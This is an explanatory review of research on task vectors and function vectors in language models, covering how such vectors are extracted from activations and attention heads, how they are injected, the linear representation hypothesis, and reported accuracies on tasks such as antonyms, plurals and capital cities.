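# Are precise tasks represented as single directions inside language models?

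## What does it mean for a task to be one direction?

A task vector is a list of numbers that makes a language model perform a task when a researcher adds it to the model's internal state. A model that receives only the word "hot" will normally continue with ordinary text. If a researcher adds an antonym vector, the model will often answer "cold", and the same vector will often produce "small" from "big". The first such experiments appeared in 2023. They supported the idea that a language model represents each task it can do as a direction in the space of its internal states, which a researcher could find and use to make the model perform that task. How well the experiments support this idea depends on how strictly we define "direction".

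### Activations, the residual stream and in-context learning

A language model splits text into tokens, which are words or pieces of words, and predicts the next one. Nearly all current models are transformers, networks that pass the text through a stack of layers. At each layer the model holds one list of numbers for each token, usually thousands of numbers long, and this list is the token's activation at that layer. Rai, Zhou and colleagues (2024), in *A Practical Review of Mechanistic Interpretability for Transformer-Based Language Models*, write the step from one layer to the next as

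h(l) = h(l−1) + a(l) + f(l)

where h(l) is the activation at layer l. The term a(l) is the output of the attention heads, the components that bring in information from earlier tokens, and f(l) is the output of a feed-forward network, which works on one token at a time. Each layer reads the running activation and adds something to it, and researchers call this running activation the residual stream. After the last layer the model compares the final activation with a stored vector for every token in its vocabulary and turns the resulting scores into probabilities. GPT-J, an open model with 6 billion parameters that features in much of the early work on task vectors, has 28 layers with 16 attention heads in each.

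Because the residual stream is a sum, a researcher can add a vector to it while the model runs. This is called injection, which can also mean replacing the activation entirely. Researchers usually inject at the last token of the prompt, from which the model predicts the next token.

The search for task vectors starts from in-context learning, in which a model picks up a task from examples in its prompt. Hendel, Geva and Globerson (2023), in *In-Context Learning Creates Task Vectors*, give the prompt "Apple → Red, Lime → Green, Corn →", which a model completes with "Yellow". A prompt with several worked examples is called few-shot, and one with none is called zero-shot. The model's weights, the numbers fixed by training, don't change as it reads the prompt, so whatever it has gathered about the task from the prompt must be in its activations. One can then test whether that information also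 works in a different prompt. *Attention Mean Fields Predict Average Representation Dynamics and Reveal Context-Specific Computation* (2026) describes this test with antonyms. When a vector extracted from prompts such as "hot: cold, fast: slow" is injected into the zero-shot prompt "good:", the model answers "bad".

### Projecting onto a direction and adding a vector

Suppose an activation held only two numbers, h = (3, 1), and let v = (0.6, 0.8), a vector of length 1. The direction of v is the line through the origin and v. We project h onto this line by multiplying the matching entries of h and v and adding the products, which gives 3 × 0.6 + 1 × 0.8 = 2.6. The result measures how far h extends along v.

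Adding a multiple of v to the activation h gives h' = h + αv, where α sets the strength. With α = 2, the new activation is (3 + 1.2, 1 + 1.6) = (4.2, 2.6), and its projection onto v is 4.6, which is 2 more than before. The projection onto the perpendicular vector w = (0.8, −0.6) stays at 1.8. *A Survey on the Linear Representation Hypothesis* (Lee, Canby and colleagues, 2026) shows that for a v of any length, the addition raises the score along v by α‖v‖², or α times the squared length of v.

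This increase follows from arithmetic alone and would happen with any vectors. We can't infer from it what the model will do next, because that depends on whether later layers respond to that direction. The length of the injected vector also matters. The vectors v and 10v point in the same direction, but adding v may have no visible effect while adding 10v may wreck the output.

### Reading, triggering and mechanism

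"The model represents the antonym task as a direction" can mean three things, which differ considerably in strength. The reading claim is that an observer can tell from the activation's projection onto the direction that the antonym task is active. The triggering claim is that adding the vector to the activation makes the model give antonyms. The mechanism claim is that the direction contains whatever turns each word into its opposite.

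Being able to read a task from a model's activations does not guarantee that those activations can trigger it. *Just-in-time and distributed task representations in language models* (2025) tested both on the same prompts. A decoder could identify which of 14 tasks a prompt contained from tokens throughout the context, but activations that restored the task when injected into a zero-shot prompt formed only at certain tokens. *Can one extract and inject task vectors in language models?* (2026), a replication on Gemma-3 models of 270 million to 4 billion parameters, found a similar gap between kinds of task, with injection achieving 74–115% recovery on natural-language tasks and only 15–28% on algorithmic ones. There is also some evidence that recognising a task and triggering it involve different directions. *Extracting SAE task features for ICL* used a sparse autoencoder, a network that rewrites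 activations as sums of a few directions from a large learned dictionary. It found one class of directions that detects the task from the examples and another that encodes the task for the model to execute later.

The mechanism claim is much stronger than either, and the antonym task shows why. The researcher adds the same v whether the prompt is "hot" or "big", so v cannot be what makes one answer "cold" and the other "small". The difference must come from the rest of the activation, which carries the input word, and from the remaining layers that process it. Even if v somehow stored a complete list of opposites, some other part of the model would have to look up the right entry.

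For antonyms, v cannot work by shifting the representation of one word onto that of another. Older work on word vectors had found such offsets, with roughly the same step leading from "king" to "queen" as from "man" to "woman". *Function Vectors in Large Language Models* (Todd, Li and colleagues, 2023) gives a short proof that this fails for antonyms. Let w be the vector for "big" and w' the vector for "small". If adding v to a word always gave its antonym, then w + v = w' and w' + v = w. Substituting one equation into the other gives 2v = 0, so v is zero and the two words have the same vector, which they do not. The same argument applies to any task that undoes itself when repeated.

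Yet adding a fixed vector does make GPT-J produce antonyms, so the vector must be doing something other than shifting words. Todd and colleagues built theirs, which they call a function vector, by summing the average outputs of a few selected attention heads. In their account, it triggers a procedure that the model carries out in later layers, much as a program can refer to a function by name without containing its code at that point. Adding the vector in the early and middle layers had strong effects, while adding it in the late layers had almost none. This fits their account, since a simple shift of the word's representation should work in the late layers too. The vector's effect therefore depends on work that intermediate layers do after the injection, though the experiment doesn't show what that work is.

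### Precise tasks and broad behaviours

Some of the confidence in task directions comes from related work that adds vectors to change a model's general manner. Lee and colleagues list many such cases, including a shift from negative to positive sentiment in GPT2-XL, GPT-J, OPT and LLaMA3 8B; changes in political perspective in LLaMA2 7B, Mistral 7B and Vicuna 7B; and a direction in Claude 3 Sonnet that turns its output towards the Golden Gate Bridge. These are broad changes in tone, topic or attitude, and a great many different texts would count as success. The desired change is also much the same for every prompt, so it is not very surprising that adding one constant vector can produce it.

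A precise task requires a specific answer for each input. For example, the plural of "mouse" is "mice", so making a model more likely to produce plural nouns in general is not enough. The correct output changes with each input while the added vector stays the same, so steering sentiment or topic with a single vector is only weak evidence that one vector can produce correct plurals or antonyms.

The two kinds of task differ by degree. If the input is "March", the instruction "name a month" has twelve acceptable answers, and a vector that raised the probability of every month name equally would be enough. "Name a later month in the same year" has nine, April to December, so the answer depends on the input. "Name the month three later" has only one, June, which depends on both the input and the number three. A vector may encode the coarse task but not the precise one, and accuracy alone can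 hide this because a model that picks months at random will be right about one time in twelve.

*The imposters among us* describes a case close to this, with vectors for the task "shift by k months" extracted from Llama-3.2-3B using prompts that contained few distinct months. The vectors looked sound, because those from separate halves of the prompts pointed almost exactly the same way (a cosine similarity of at least 0.99, where 1 means identical directions), and injecting them tripled zero-shot accuracy. But they triggered "name a month next to this one", whatever the value of k, so they satisfied the triggering claim for a task that nobody had meant to test.

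### The linear representation hypothesis

The general theory behind task directions is the linear representation hypothesis, which holds that models represent features as directions in activation space. A feature here is any property or relation that a researcher tries to measure or alter, such as whether a text is in French. Lee and colleagues counted 11 new papers using the phrase "linear representation hypothesis" in 2023 and 447 in 2025.

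They also use a distinction that Lewis Smith drew in 2024. In the strong form of the hypothesis, all features that a network uses are directions, while in the weak form, some are. There are already counterexamples to the strong form, including days of the week, which some models arrange in a circle. No counterexample can refute the weak form, because whenever a feature turns out not to be a direction, a defender can reply that it was never one of the "some".

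*A Geometric Notion of Causal Probing* (2023) starts from the "linear subspace hypothesis", which holds that all the information about a concept, such as whether a verb is singular or plural, lies in one linear subspace. A subspace is the set of all combinations of several directions, so this hypothesis allows more than one direction. It is also more demanding than the reading claim, because an observer may be able to recognise a concept from one direction while plenty of information about it lies elsewhere. The paper found that erasing a linear subspace removed most, but not all, of the information about verbal number, which strongly supports the hypothesis for that concept without fully confirming it.

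*The Linear Representation Hypothesis and the Geometry of Large Language Models* (Park, Choe and Veitch, 2023) gives the best-known formal version, which has three parts. It covers concepts with two values, such as male and female. On the subspace reading, the difference between two words that differ only in that concept points the same way for every such pair. On the measurement reading, a linear formula applied to the activation gives the probability of each value. On the intervention reading, adding a suitable vector changes the concept and leaves unrelated concepts alone.

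The link between subspace and measurement takes one line of algebra. Write λ for the model's final activation and γ(y) for the stored vector of an output word y. The model gives y a probability proportional to exp(λ·γ(y)), where the dot stands for multiplying matching entries and adding. The log-odds of "queen" against "king" are then

log [P(queen) / P(king)] = λ · (γ(queen) − γ(king))

Suppose the difference γ(queen) − γ(king) points in the same direction as γ(woman) − γ(man) and the differences for all the other pairs. Then projecting λ onto that direction gives the log-odds for every pair, up to a positive factor that may vary from pair to pair.

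A vector added to intervene on gender must raise the odds of "queen" over "king" without changing the odds of, say, the French "roi" over "king". This vector generally differs from the one used to measure gender. Park and colleagues redefine "perpendicular" so that concepts that can vary independently, such as language and gender, are perpendicular to each other. Under this "causal inner product", the two vectors point in the same direction. Under the ordinary definition they may not, so even for a concept as simple as gender, "the direction" may refer to two different lines.

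They tested the scheme on LLaMA-2 with 7 billion parameters, using 27 concepts that included verb forms, plurals, translation and capital cities. For 26 of them, the differences between paired words lined up with a common direction much better than differences between random words did. The exception was the relation from a thing to its part. In one intervention, they gave the model the context "Long live the", which it would have continued with "king". As they added more of the male-to-female vector, "queen" became the most likely next word and "king" dropped out of the top five.

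Several of these concepts look like precise tasks, so the result is evidence that some word relations come close to being fixed steps. That evidence is limited, because the differences can line up better than chance without one average step taking "France" to "Paris" rather than "Madrid". The list also includes the ordered relation from small to big, which can have a consistent direction because it runs only one way, whereas the antonym task has to run both ways. The evidence for independence is also open to doubt, since Lee and colleagues point to later work showing that even random concepts come out nearly perpendicular in spaces with so many dimensions.

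Measurement corresponds to reading and intervention to triggering, so neither amounts to the mechanism claim. The subspace version describes how pairs of words are arranged. Rai and colleagues make the same division by separating the study of features from the study of circuits. Research on features examines what information an activation encodes, while research on circuits examines how the model extracts and uses that information. Circuits are the pathways of computation that connect features and produce behaviour.

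### When the claim becomes testable

By September 2026, *The Linear Representation Hypothesis Needs a Group Action* (2026) had concluded that the hypothesis is a family of hypotheses that differ over which representations they treat as the same. Lee and colleagues conclude, more practically, that "Is the hypothesis true?" is not a well-defined question. A claim about linear representation can be tested only if it specifies a model, a location within the model, a feature and a set of data.

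Their examples show that the definition of the feature and the choice of data both matter. Researchers trained a small GPT model on records of the board game Othello and used a linear formula to read the state of the board from its activations. The formula was right only 62–75% of the time when it classified pieces as black or white, but accuracy rose to 99% at the fourth of the model's seven layers when it classified them as "my" pieces or "your" pieces. Only the definition of the feature had changed. In a test of the well-known word vectors called GloVe, accuracy was 75% on one collection of analogies and under 30% on a larger one.

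The theory is hard to apply to task vectors because it covers a different part of the network. Park and colleagues prove their results for the final activation, immediately before the model scores its vocabulary, and say they do not address intermediate layers. But experiments on sentiment, political perspective and truthfulness usually find that reading and steering work best in the middle of the network, and task vectors are also most effective well before the end. According to Lee and colleagues, nobody has yet explained this mismatch. Until someone does, proofs about the last layer give little reason to expect a task direction in the middle.

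Their proposed definition separates forming a representation from using it, which matches the earlier distinction between reading and triggering. A feature is linearly represented at a location if some linear formula predicts it from the activation there, with an average error below a stated tolerance over the stated data. The model uses the representation if changing it in a specified way produces the corresponding change in the output.

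Todd and colleagues tested an antonym vector in GPT-J, counting only words for which the model already gave the right antonym after ten examples. They used prompts of the form 'The word "x", means' and added the vector at layer 9. The correct antonym appeared within five generated tokens in 55.2% of cases, against 1.5% without the vector. These details make the claim testable, but whether it passes depends on how many errors are acceptable. The increase shows that the vector affects behaviour, yet the model still failed on nearly half of the words it could handle with examples. A claim about a precise task must also specify how fine the task is, because the month vectors would pass if the stated feature were "names a nearby month".

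### Two expectations

In early experiments, Hendel and colleagues concluded that in-context learning works by compressing the examples in the prompt into a single task vector, which then guides the model to the answer for each new input. Todd and colleagues described compact vector representations of functions that researchers can extract from a model. *Revisiting the Systematicity in Negation in the Era of In-Context Learning* (2026) suggests that if one vector can represent a task and execute it for arbitrary inputs, language models might have a kind of systematicity, representing a rule separately from the cases it applies to. On this hopeful reading, most tasks that a model can do should have a direction, and finding it should explain much of how the model does the task.

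The sceptical hypothesis is that the mechanism of a precise task rarely lies within one direction. Even if this is true, one direction could still be used to read the task or to trigger it very reliably, so high accuracy after injection does not refute the hypothesis. Hendel and colleagues tested fairly simple tasks with one-token answers, and they state that they do not explain how the model forms or uses the vector. Two years later, *Understanding Task Vectors in In-Context Learning* (2025) still called the mechanism poorly understood. It conjectures that an injected vector acts like a single representative example placed in the prompt. If so, the model would still have to work out each answer much as it does from ordinary examples.

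The sceptic could be right in at least two ways. A vector may trigger a task while the computation happens elsewhere, as the antonym case suggests. Or one vector may not be enough even to trigger the task. In *One Task Vector is not Enough*, Tikhonov, Oseledets and Tutubalina (2026) found that complex tasks in Llama-3-8B rely on several vectors, each specific to a subtask.

The word "rarely" allows for exceptions, though. If a relation is a fixed step from one word to another, adding the vector completes most of the task and leaves little for later layers to compute. Todd and colleagues mention earlier work in which this kind of vector arithmetic succeeded in a network's late layers, where their own function vectors failed. The disagreement is therefore partly about how many precise tasks resemble a fixed step and how many resemble antonyms.

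## How is a task vector extracted, and what did it first show?

In October 2023 two groups independently reported that one vector could replace the examples in a prompt. Hendel and colleagues copied the vector from a single activation, while Todd and colleagues assembled it from the outputs of a few attention heads. Other researchers subtract one average activation from another, a method that comes from work on steering a model's general behaviour. All three methods produce a vector the same length as an activation, but the vectors' contents differ, and a successful injection shows something different about the task in each case.

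### Copying the activation at the separator

Hendel and colleagues divide in-context learning into two steps. The model first works out a rule from the examples and then applies it to the query, which is the last input in the prompt. If S stands for the examples, x for the query and θ for a vector that stores the rule, their hypothesis is that

output(S, x) = f(x; θ), where θ depends only on S.

An ordinary prompt cannot test this because the two steps overlap. In "hot → cold, big → small, fast →", the activation at the last arrow depends on "fast" as well as on the examples, and later layers can still look back at the examples while they produce the answer. The recipe keeps the steps apart:

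1. Write a prompt with several examples of the task and end it with a dummy query, an arbitrary input followed by an arrow.
2. Run the model and copy the activation at that last arrow after layer L. This activation is θ.
3. Run the model on a new prompt that contains only the real query and an arrow, such as "fast →".
4. At layer L, replace the arrow's activation with θ and let the remaining layers finish.

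The dummy query keeps "fast" out of θ, and the new prompt has no examples for the later layers to use. Replacing the arrow's activation also removes anything it held about "fast", so the later layers have to get the word from its own token. If the model now answers "slow", θ cannot have contained the answer, because the prompt used to extract θ didn't include the question.

The only free choice is the layer L. Hendel and colleagues tried the layers on a separate development set and kept the best one. Accuracy peaked at a similar intermediate layer in the LLaMA models with 7, 13 and 30 billion parameters, although these models have 32, 40 and 60 layers. The group borrowed the name "task vector" from earlier research on directions in a model's weight space, which are a different kind of object.

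### Building an antonym vector from attention heads

A whole activation contains everything the model has gathered at that token, including information unrelated to the task. To be more selective, Todd and colleagues searched only the attention heads, because information about the task has to move from the examples to the end of the prompt.

For antonyms they started with 2,398 word pairs in which each word is a single token. They wrote prompts with ten pairs followed by an eleventh word, placing each input after "Q:" and each output after "A:". They kept only prompts for which GPT-J ranked the right answer first, and ran the model on 100 of them. GPT-J has 448 attention heads, and for each one they averaged the output at the last token:

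ā(head, task) = average of a(head, prompt) over the task's prompts

The query word changes from prompt to prompt, so averaging should cancel most of what is specific to any one word and keep what the antonym prompts share.

They then had to find out which heads matter. For this they took 25 ten-example prompts per task and shuffled the outputs, so that "hot" might appear with "small" and "big" with "awake". These prompts have the usual format and vocabulary but no consistent rule. While GPT-J read such a prompt, the researchers replaced the output of a single head with that head's average from the intact prompts and measured the change in the probability of the right answer:

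effect(head) = P(right answer, head replaced) − P(right answer, head unchanged)

For example, if the probability of "cold" rose from 0.10 to 0.14, the head's effect on that prompt would be 0.04. They averaged the effects over prompts and 18 tasks, and selected the ten heads with the highest averages. The strongest head in GPT-J had an average effect of only about 0.05, so no head restores a task by itself. The ten heads mostly attend to the example outputs, where one would expect to find information about the rule.

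The antonym vector is the sum of the antonym averages for these ten heads:

v(antonym) = Σ ā(head, antonym), summed over the ten selected heads

The same ten heads are used for every task. The antonym and plural vectors differ because those heads produce different average outputs on antonym examples than on plural examples. In GPT-J, accuracy improved little beyond ten heads for most tasks. The group used more heads for larger models: 20 for Llama 2 7B, 50 for Llama 2 13B and GPT-NeoX, and 100 for Llama 2 70B.

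To use the vector, they gave GPT-J a zero-shot prompt with one new word and added v to the last token's activation at layer 9. They also tested other layers and found that a point about a third of the way through the network worked well, so they used it for most experiments. This is layer 15 of 44 in GPT-NeoX and layer 26 of 80 in Llama 2 70B. In one run, adding the antonym vector produced the right answer for 48.2% of the words that GPT-J answered correctly when given ten examples.

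Some of the ten heads come after layer 9, such as one in layer 12 and another in layer 24, so the vector includes outputs that the model would normally produce much later. The heads' outputs can be added together because all heads write into the same residual stream. GPT-J therefore never produces the antonym vector as an activation at layer 9, whereas Hendel and colleagues inject an activation that the model has produced. Todd and colleagues tested whether moving the outputs to layer 9 matters by adding each head's average at the head's own layer instead. On zero-shot prompts, the results were about the same for most of their six main tasks, worse for English to French and better for the past tense.

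Da Silva, Sethuraman and colleagues (2025), in *Steering off Course*, cover both kinds of injection with one formula:

h' = βh + αv

Setting β to 0 and α to 1 replaces the activation with the task vector, as Hendel and colleagues do. Setting both to 1 adds the vector to the activation, preserving the activation's information about the query.

### Subtracting a baseline

Before they turned to attention heads, Todd and colleagues averaged the whole activation at the last token over many antonym prompts. When they added this average to a zero-shot prompt at layer 12 of GPT-J, the model gave the right antonym 24.3% of the time.

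One reason for the modest result may be that the average contains a large component unrelated to the task. Jorgensen, Cope and colleagues (2023), in *Improving Activation Steering in Language Models with Mean-Centring*, point out that a model's activations do not spread evenly around zero but share a common offset. They write each activation as

x = cf + b + n

where f is the vector for the task, c its strength, b the common offset and n whatever is peculiar to one text. Averaging over many prompts removes n but not b. If we add the average to a new activation, which already contains b, we add the offset a second time. Jorgensen and colleagues estimate b by averaging activations over general training text, and subtract it. On Todd's six main tasks in GPT-J, this raised accuracy at layer 15 from 29.2% to 45.7%. Capital cities and French translation gained a great deal, while antonyms gained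 only a little.

The mean-difference recipe uses zero-shot prompts as the baseline instead. Nadaf (2026), in *Steerable but Not Decodable*, gives it as

v = mean(h, few-shot) − mean(h, zero-shot)

with 15 prompts of each kind and activations from the final token, and then adds αv to a new activation. With α = 1, the addition moves the average zero-shot activation exactly onto the average few-shot activation. Each prompt keeps its own deviation from the average, which should include the query word. Nadaf tried strengths from 0.5 to 5 across the layers of models with 7 to 9 billion parameters and reported the best combination, so the resulting accuracies are best cases.

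Subtraction removes only what the two sets of prompts have in common. A few-shot prompt has task information that a zero-shot prompt lacks, but it is also longer and contains examples, and all of these differences can end up in v. The choice of baseline can determine whether the vector works. Brumley, Kwon and colleagues (2024), in *Comparing Bottom-Up and Top-Down Steering Approaches on In-Context Learning Tasks*, tested a related method, in-context vectors, which compares pairs of prompts and adds its vector at every layer. With the method's original format, Llama 2-Chat 7B capitalised words with 25.9% accuracy, slightly below its 28.8% with no vector. When they gave both prompts in a pair the same question, with the right answer in one and random words in the other, accuracy rose to 66.5%.

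The choice of layer can matter as much as the choice of baseline. In their main comparison, Todd and colleagues report 57.5% accuracy for function vectors in GPT-J and 9.5% for plain averaged activations. They appear to have tested both at layer 9, which suits function vectors. Jorgensen and colleagues got 29.2% from plain averages at layer 15 on the same tasks, so part of the gap comes from the layer. Function vectors still did much better than plain averages at either layer.

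### How well the first vectors worked

Hendel and colleagues tested seven models on 18 tasks with one-token answers, covering letters and lists, translation, grammar and factual knowledge. The models were LLaMA 7B, 13B and 30B, GPT-J, and Pythia 2.8B, 6.9B and 12B. With the injected vector, the models kept around 80–90% of the accuracy they had with examples, while accuracy with neither examples nor vector was 10–20%. On antonyms, LLaMA 13B scored 19% with neither, 74% with the vector and 80% with examples.

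These averages include some tasks that the models could often do without examples or a vector. LLaMA 30B named the first item of a list 96% of the time without either and 98% with the vector, so we can learn almost nothing from that result. Given only a word and an arrow, GPT-J produced the antonym 43% of the time, and the vector raised this to 68%. On other tasks, models were much less accurate with the vector than with examples. Pythia 2.8B translated English to Spanish correctly 26% of the time with the vector and 76% with examples, and GPT-J converted capital letters to lower case 46% of the time with the vector and 100% with examples. In LLaMA 13B, the vector for the next letter of the alphabet gave the right answer every time, but the vector for the previous letter did so only 34% of the time, compared with 50% for examples.

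The group also tested whether the vector could override the examples in a prompt. They gave a model examples of one task, such as turning verbs into the past tense, and injected the vector for another, such as adding "-ing". The model performed the injected task with 95% accuracy. When they injected "first item" into a prompt with examples of "last item", accuracy on the injected task was 78%. The paper does not name the model used. It suggests that the later layers rely much more on the injected vector than on the examples, which they could still read.

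In LLaMA 7B, Hendel and colleagues extracted 50 vectors for each task from different examples and dummy queries. Vectors for the same task lay closer together than vectors for different tasks, as we would expect if each vector mainly encodes its task. Clustering alone does not establish whether the shared part is one direction or several.

Todd and colleagues used more than 40 tasks and scored them more selectively. Their main results count only queries that the model answered correctly after ten examples, so a score of 50% means that the model answered half of those queries correctly with the vector. Function vectors raised average zero-shot accuracy on six main tasks from 5.5% to 57.5% in GPT-J, from 6.7% to 57.1% in GPT-NeoX (20 billion parameters), and from 8.2% to 83.8% in Llama 2 70B. On 34 further tasks, accuracy with the vector was 46.1% in GPT-J and 74.2% in Llama 2 70B. The vector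 had little effect on a few tasks in GPT-J, including synonyms and matching athletes to their sports.

Accuracy was much higher when the vector was added to prompts with shuffled examples, reaching 90.8% in GPT-J, but GPT-J got 39.1% of those prompts right without any vector. Shuffled examples still show the format and the kind of word expected as an answer, so the vector needs to add less information.

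A vector that worked only in the "Q:" and "A:" format might have captured the format rather than the task. Across 20 other templates, GPT-J's average zero-shot accuracy was 40.0% with the vector and 6.2% without it. In tests that placed the query word in five ordinary sentences, the antonym vector produced the right word in 46.0–67.7% of cases, depending on the sentence, and the plural vector in 36.0–82.9%. Given "A couple years ago I visited Mongolia, and" along with the vector for capital cities, GPT-J continued with "I was in Ulaanbaatar".

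The sentence tests are more lenient than the others. The researchers added the vector at every generated token as well as at the end of the prompt, and accepted an answer anywhere in the first five tokens, or the first ten for capitals. This may explain why the past-tense vector scored only 19.7% on zero-shot prompts in one run but 49.3–67.2% in four of the five sentences. The French vector was extracted from single words, but it sometimes made GPT-J continue the rest of the sentence in French too. This weakens the claim that the vector represents a precise task, because it also carried a general preference for French.

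The vectors began to lose their effect at around layers 20–25 of 40 in Llama 2 13B, and after layer 48 of 80 in Llama 2 70B. Todd and colleagues also tested tasks with longer cycles than antonyms. With a "next item" vector, GPT-J answered "December" with "January" and "z" with "a". Without the vector, it repeated the input. A fixed step between words cannot produce these cycles, for the same reason it cannot produce antonyms.

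### Rebuilding a vector from its vocabulary

A function vector might work simply by making certain words more likely. For instance, a vector that made the names of capital cities more likely would lead to some correct answers without encoding which city belongs to which country. Researchers can examine this with the logit lens, which passes a vector through the model's output layer and lists the words with the highest scores.

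When Hendel and colleagues decoded task vectors from LLaMA 13B into words, they found words that described the task. The French-to-English vector gave "English" and "translate", although neither word had appeared in the prompt. In Pythia 12B, the vector for the same task gave mostly single letters and common words such as "the" and "in", but it still reached 68% accuracy, so a vector can work well without decoding to words that describe its task.

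In GPT-J, Todd and colleagues found that the plural vector decoded to plural nouns such as "cards" and "helmets", and the capitals vector to cities such as "Moscow" and "Paris". The antonym vector decoded to "lesser", "counterpart" and "negate", which suggest opposition but are not the answers to most queries. They then tested whether these words were enough to explain the vector's effect. They took the probabilities that a function vector assigned to its top 100 words, optimised a new vector to give nearly the same probabilities for those words, and injected it in place of the original. They repeated this with the full vocabulary of about 50,000 tokens.

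| Task (GPT-J, zero-shot) | Original vector | Rebuilt from top 100 words | Rebuilt from full vocabulary |
|---|---|---|---|
| Antonym | 48.2% | 4.8% | 39.6% |
| Capitalise | 70.5% | 5.7% | 51.5% |
| Country to capital | 83.2% | 58.1% | 29.0% |
| English to French | 44.7% | 4.8% | 42.0% |
| Present to past | 19.7% | 4.4% | 6.8% |
| Singular to plural | 47.0% | 23.3% | 27.4% |

The top 100 words preserved about 70% of the original accuracy for capitals but only a tenth for antonyms. The capitals result makes sense because the list of likely answers is short, so the model may need only a push towards the right category. Favouring a category of words therefore explains much of the performance on capitals but very little of it on antonyms.

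The last column is harder to interpret. An activation in GPT-J has 4,096 numbers, so a vector that matches some 50,000 probabilities should closely resemble the original. But the output layer rescales activations before it scores words, so two vectors of different lengths can give the same probabilities and still have different effects when injected. The matches were also slightly imperfect. These two problems may explain why the capitals vector did worse when rebuilt from the full vocabulary than from 100 words. The results for the top 100 words are firmer evidence that, for most of these tasks, knowing which words the vector makes most likely is not enough to reproduce its effect.

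Todd and colleagues also looked at which words became more likely after injection, which gives stronger evidence that the vector triggers a precise task. When the query was "Syria", the capitals vector raised the log-probability of "Damascus" by 4.9 but that of "London" by only 2.2, although "London" was among the top words in the vector itself. For "static", the antonym vector raised "dynamic" by 3.7 and "destroy" by 0.2. The same vector raises the probability of different words for different queries, so the later layers must combine it with the input. Sometimes the right answer became more likely but still did not come first. GPT-J mistranslated "wolf" even though the French vector strongly raised the probability of the first part of "loup".

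### Adding and subtracting tasks

If tasks are directions, it might be possible to build a vector for a new task out of existing ones. Todd and colleagues tried this with lists such as "Italy, Russia, China, Japan, France". They extracted vectors for copying the first item (Italy), copying the last item (France) and giving the capital of the first item (Rome). From these they computed a vector for the capital of the last item (Paris):

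v(last, capital) = v(last, copy) + v(first, capital) − v(first, copy)

The formula is correct if each vector is the sum of a part for the position and a part for the operation. The two "first" parts then cancel, as do the two "copy" parts, leaving "last" plus "capital". The test therefore shows whether the model encodes position and operation separately enough for them to be recombined.

The group applied the same formula to eight tasks. Here they scored every query, including those that GPT-J got wrong with examples.

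| Task on the last item (GPT-J) | Ten examples | Extracted vector | Composed vector |
|---|---|---|---|
| Antonym | 25% | 2% | 7% |
| Capitalise | 91% | 64% | 76% |
| Country to capital | 32% | 15% | 60% |
| English to French | 45% | 16% | 6% |
| Present to past | 89% | 18% | 29% |
| Singular to plural | 90% | 28% | 29% |
| Capitalise first letter | 75% | 76% | 95% |
| Product to company | 35% | 30% | 41% |

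The composed vector beat the directly extracted one on seven of the eight tasks, and on three it also beat a prompt with ten examples. On the capitals task, it was four times as accurate as the vector extracted from examples of that task. Extraction can therefore miss a better vector, so a failed extraction is weak evidence that a task has no direction.

Composition was less reliable in other models. In Llama 2 13B, the composed capitals vector reached only 37%, while the extracted one reached 73%. The addition must have caused that failure, because a good vector for the task was available. In Llama 2 70B, the composed vector was at least as good as the extracted one on all eight tasks, with 94% for capitals. Translation into French failed in all three models, where the composed vectors scored 6%, 12% and 17%. The extracted French vectors were also poor, so the problem there may be the component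 vectors rather than the addition. Todd and colleagues suggest that composition works when the model selects an item and transforms it in separate operations, and a vector can trigger each one.

Later studies found limits to these results. Da Silva and colleagues tested both 2023 methods on up to 36 models and found no improvement in many of them. Brumley and colleagues found that function vectors in Llama 2-Chat 7B worked much better for precise tasks than for broad changes of tone.

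## Which tasks can one vector trigger?

Most tasks in the 2023 experiments, such as plurals, antonyms and capital cities, are relations between single words. One vector could trigger many of them, but a short list of successes is weak evidence of where the method stops working. Later researchers tried operations on letters, thousands of everyday instructions, answers with several parts, and whole sentences, and found many failures. A failure is evidence against a task direction only if the model can do the task when the prompt includes examples, because otherwise there is no ability for a vector extracted from such prompts to trigger.

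### Precise tasks and broad behaviours

In 2024 Brumley and colleagues compared function vectors with in-context vectors, which are computed from differences between whole activations and added at every layer. They tested Llama 2-Chat 7B on four precise tasks (antonyms, synonyms, capital cities and capitalising the first letter of a word) and two broad ones (rewriting a toxic sentence in civil language and giving a negative sentence a positive continuation). Function vectors were more accurate on all four precise tasks, but in-context vectors did better on both broad ones. On the sentiment task, the function vector made the model's continuations less positive.

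The group found a likely reason by adding up the effects of the 20 most influential attention heads for each task. The total was large for capital cities, where the function vector worked well, and small for detoxification, where it worked badly. A function vector contains only the outputs of a few heads, so it can't do much for a task that those heads barely affect. The choice of layer also mattered for the broad tasks. Adding the function vector at a later layer than usual raised performance on them by about 10%, and adding it at two middle layers raised performance by up to 21%. On the precise tasks, no other choice of layers improved on the original one.

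Brumley and colleagues suggested that in-context vectors were weaker on precise tasks because the fine mechanisms of such a task are unlikely to lie within a single direction of the whole activation space. The sceptical hypothesis comes from this remark, which they made at the end of a short workshop paper and did not test. Later results count against it as an explanation of low accuracy. Nadaf also subtracts whole activations, and the resulting vectors produce correct plurals and past tenses more than 90% of the time on average. This shows that a vector made from whole activations can trigger a precise task, though not whether the direction contains the task's mechanism.

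### Twelve tasks with predictions made in advance

Nadaf chose 12 tasks, expecting some to fail, and recorded a predicted accuracy for each before running any model. The models were Llama-3.1-8B, Gemma-2-9B and Mistral-7B-v0.3, each in a base version and an "instruct" version further trained to follow instructions. Each task had 60 to 95 input–output pairs and eight templates, which are prompts with a gap for the input. The templates for plurals included "The plural of {X} is", "plural({X}) =" and "What is the plural of {X}?".

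For each template, Nadaf extracted a vector from prompts with five examples and tested it on 50 prompts without examples. The table gives accuracy averaged over the eight templates, always at the best layer and strength.

| Task | Predicted | Average of six models | Lowest and highest model |
|---|---|---|---|
| Plural | 30–50% | 95.8% | 84.5–100% |
| Past tense | 35–55% | 91.4% | 82.3–98.2% |
| English to Spanish | 25–50% | 85.6% | 79.7–90.5% |
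| Antonym | 45–60% | 81.3% | 73.8–88.0% |
| Country to capital | 40–65% | 66.7% | 24.0–98.2% |
| First letter of a word | 5–20% | 63.2% | 35.7–77.7% |
| Colour of an object | 30–55% | 57.3% | 35.7–72.0% |
| Hypernym (the category of a thing) | 25–45% | 50.8% | 8.5–90.2% |
| Word in upper case | 0–5% | 47.3% | 3.0–86.5% |
| Synonym | 20–40% | 43.4% | 13.8–67.5% |
| Reversing a word | 0–8% | 12.6% | 2.8–39.3% |
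| Flipping sentiment | 0–5% | 11.2% | 4.5–19.8% |

Nadaf expected operations on letters to fail, but the upper-case and first-letter tasks worked, which contradicts the theory behind the predictions. Nadaf suggests that models of this size may handle such operations by matching patterns rather than working through a word letter by letter. Reversing a word and flipping sentiment mostly did fail.

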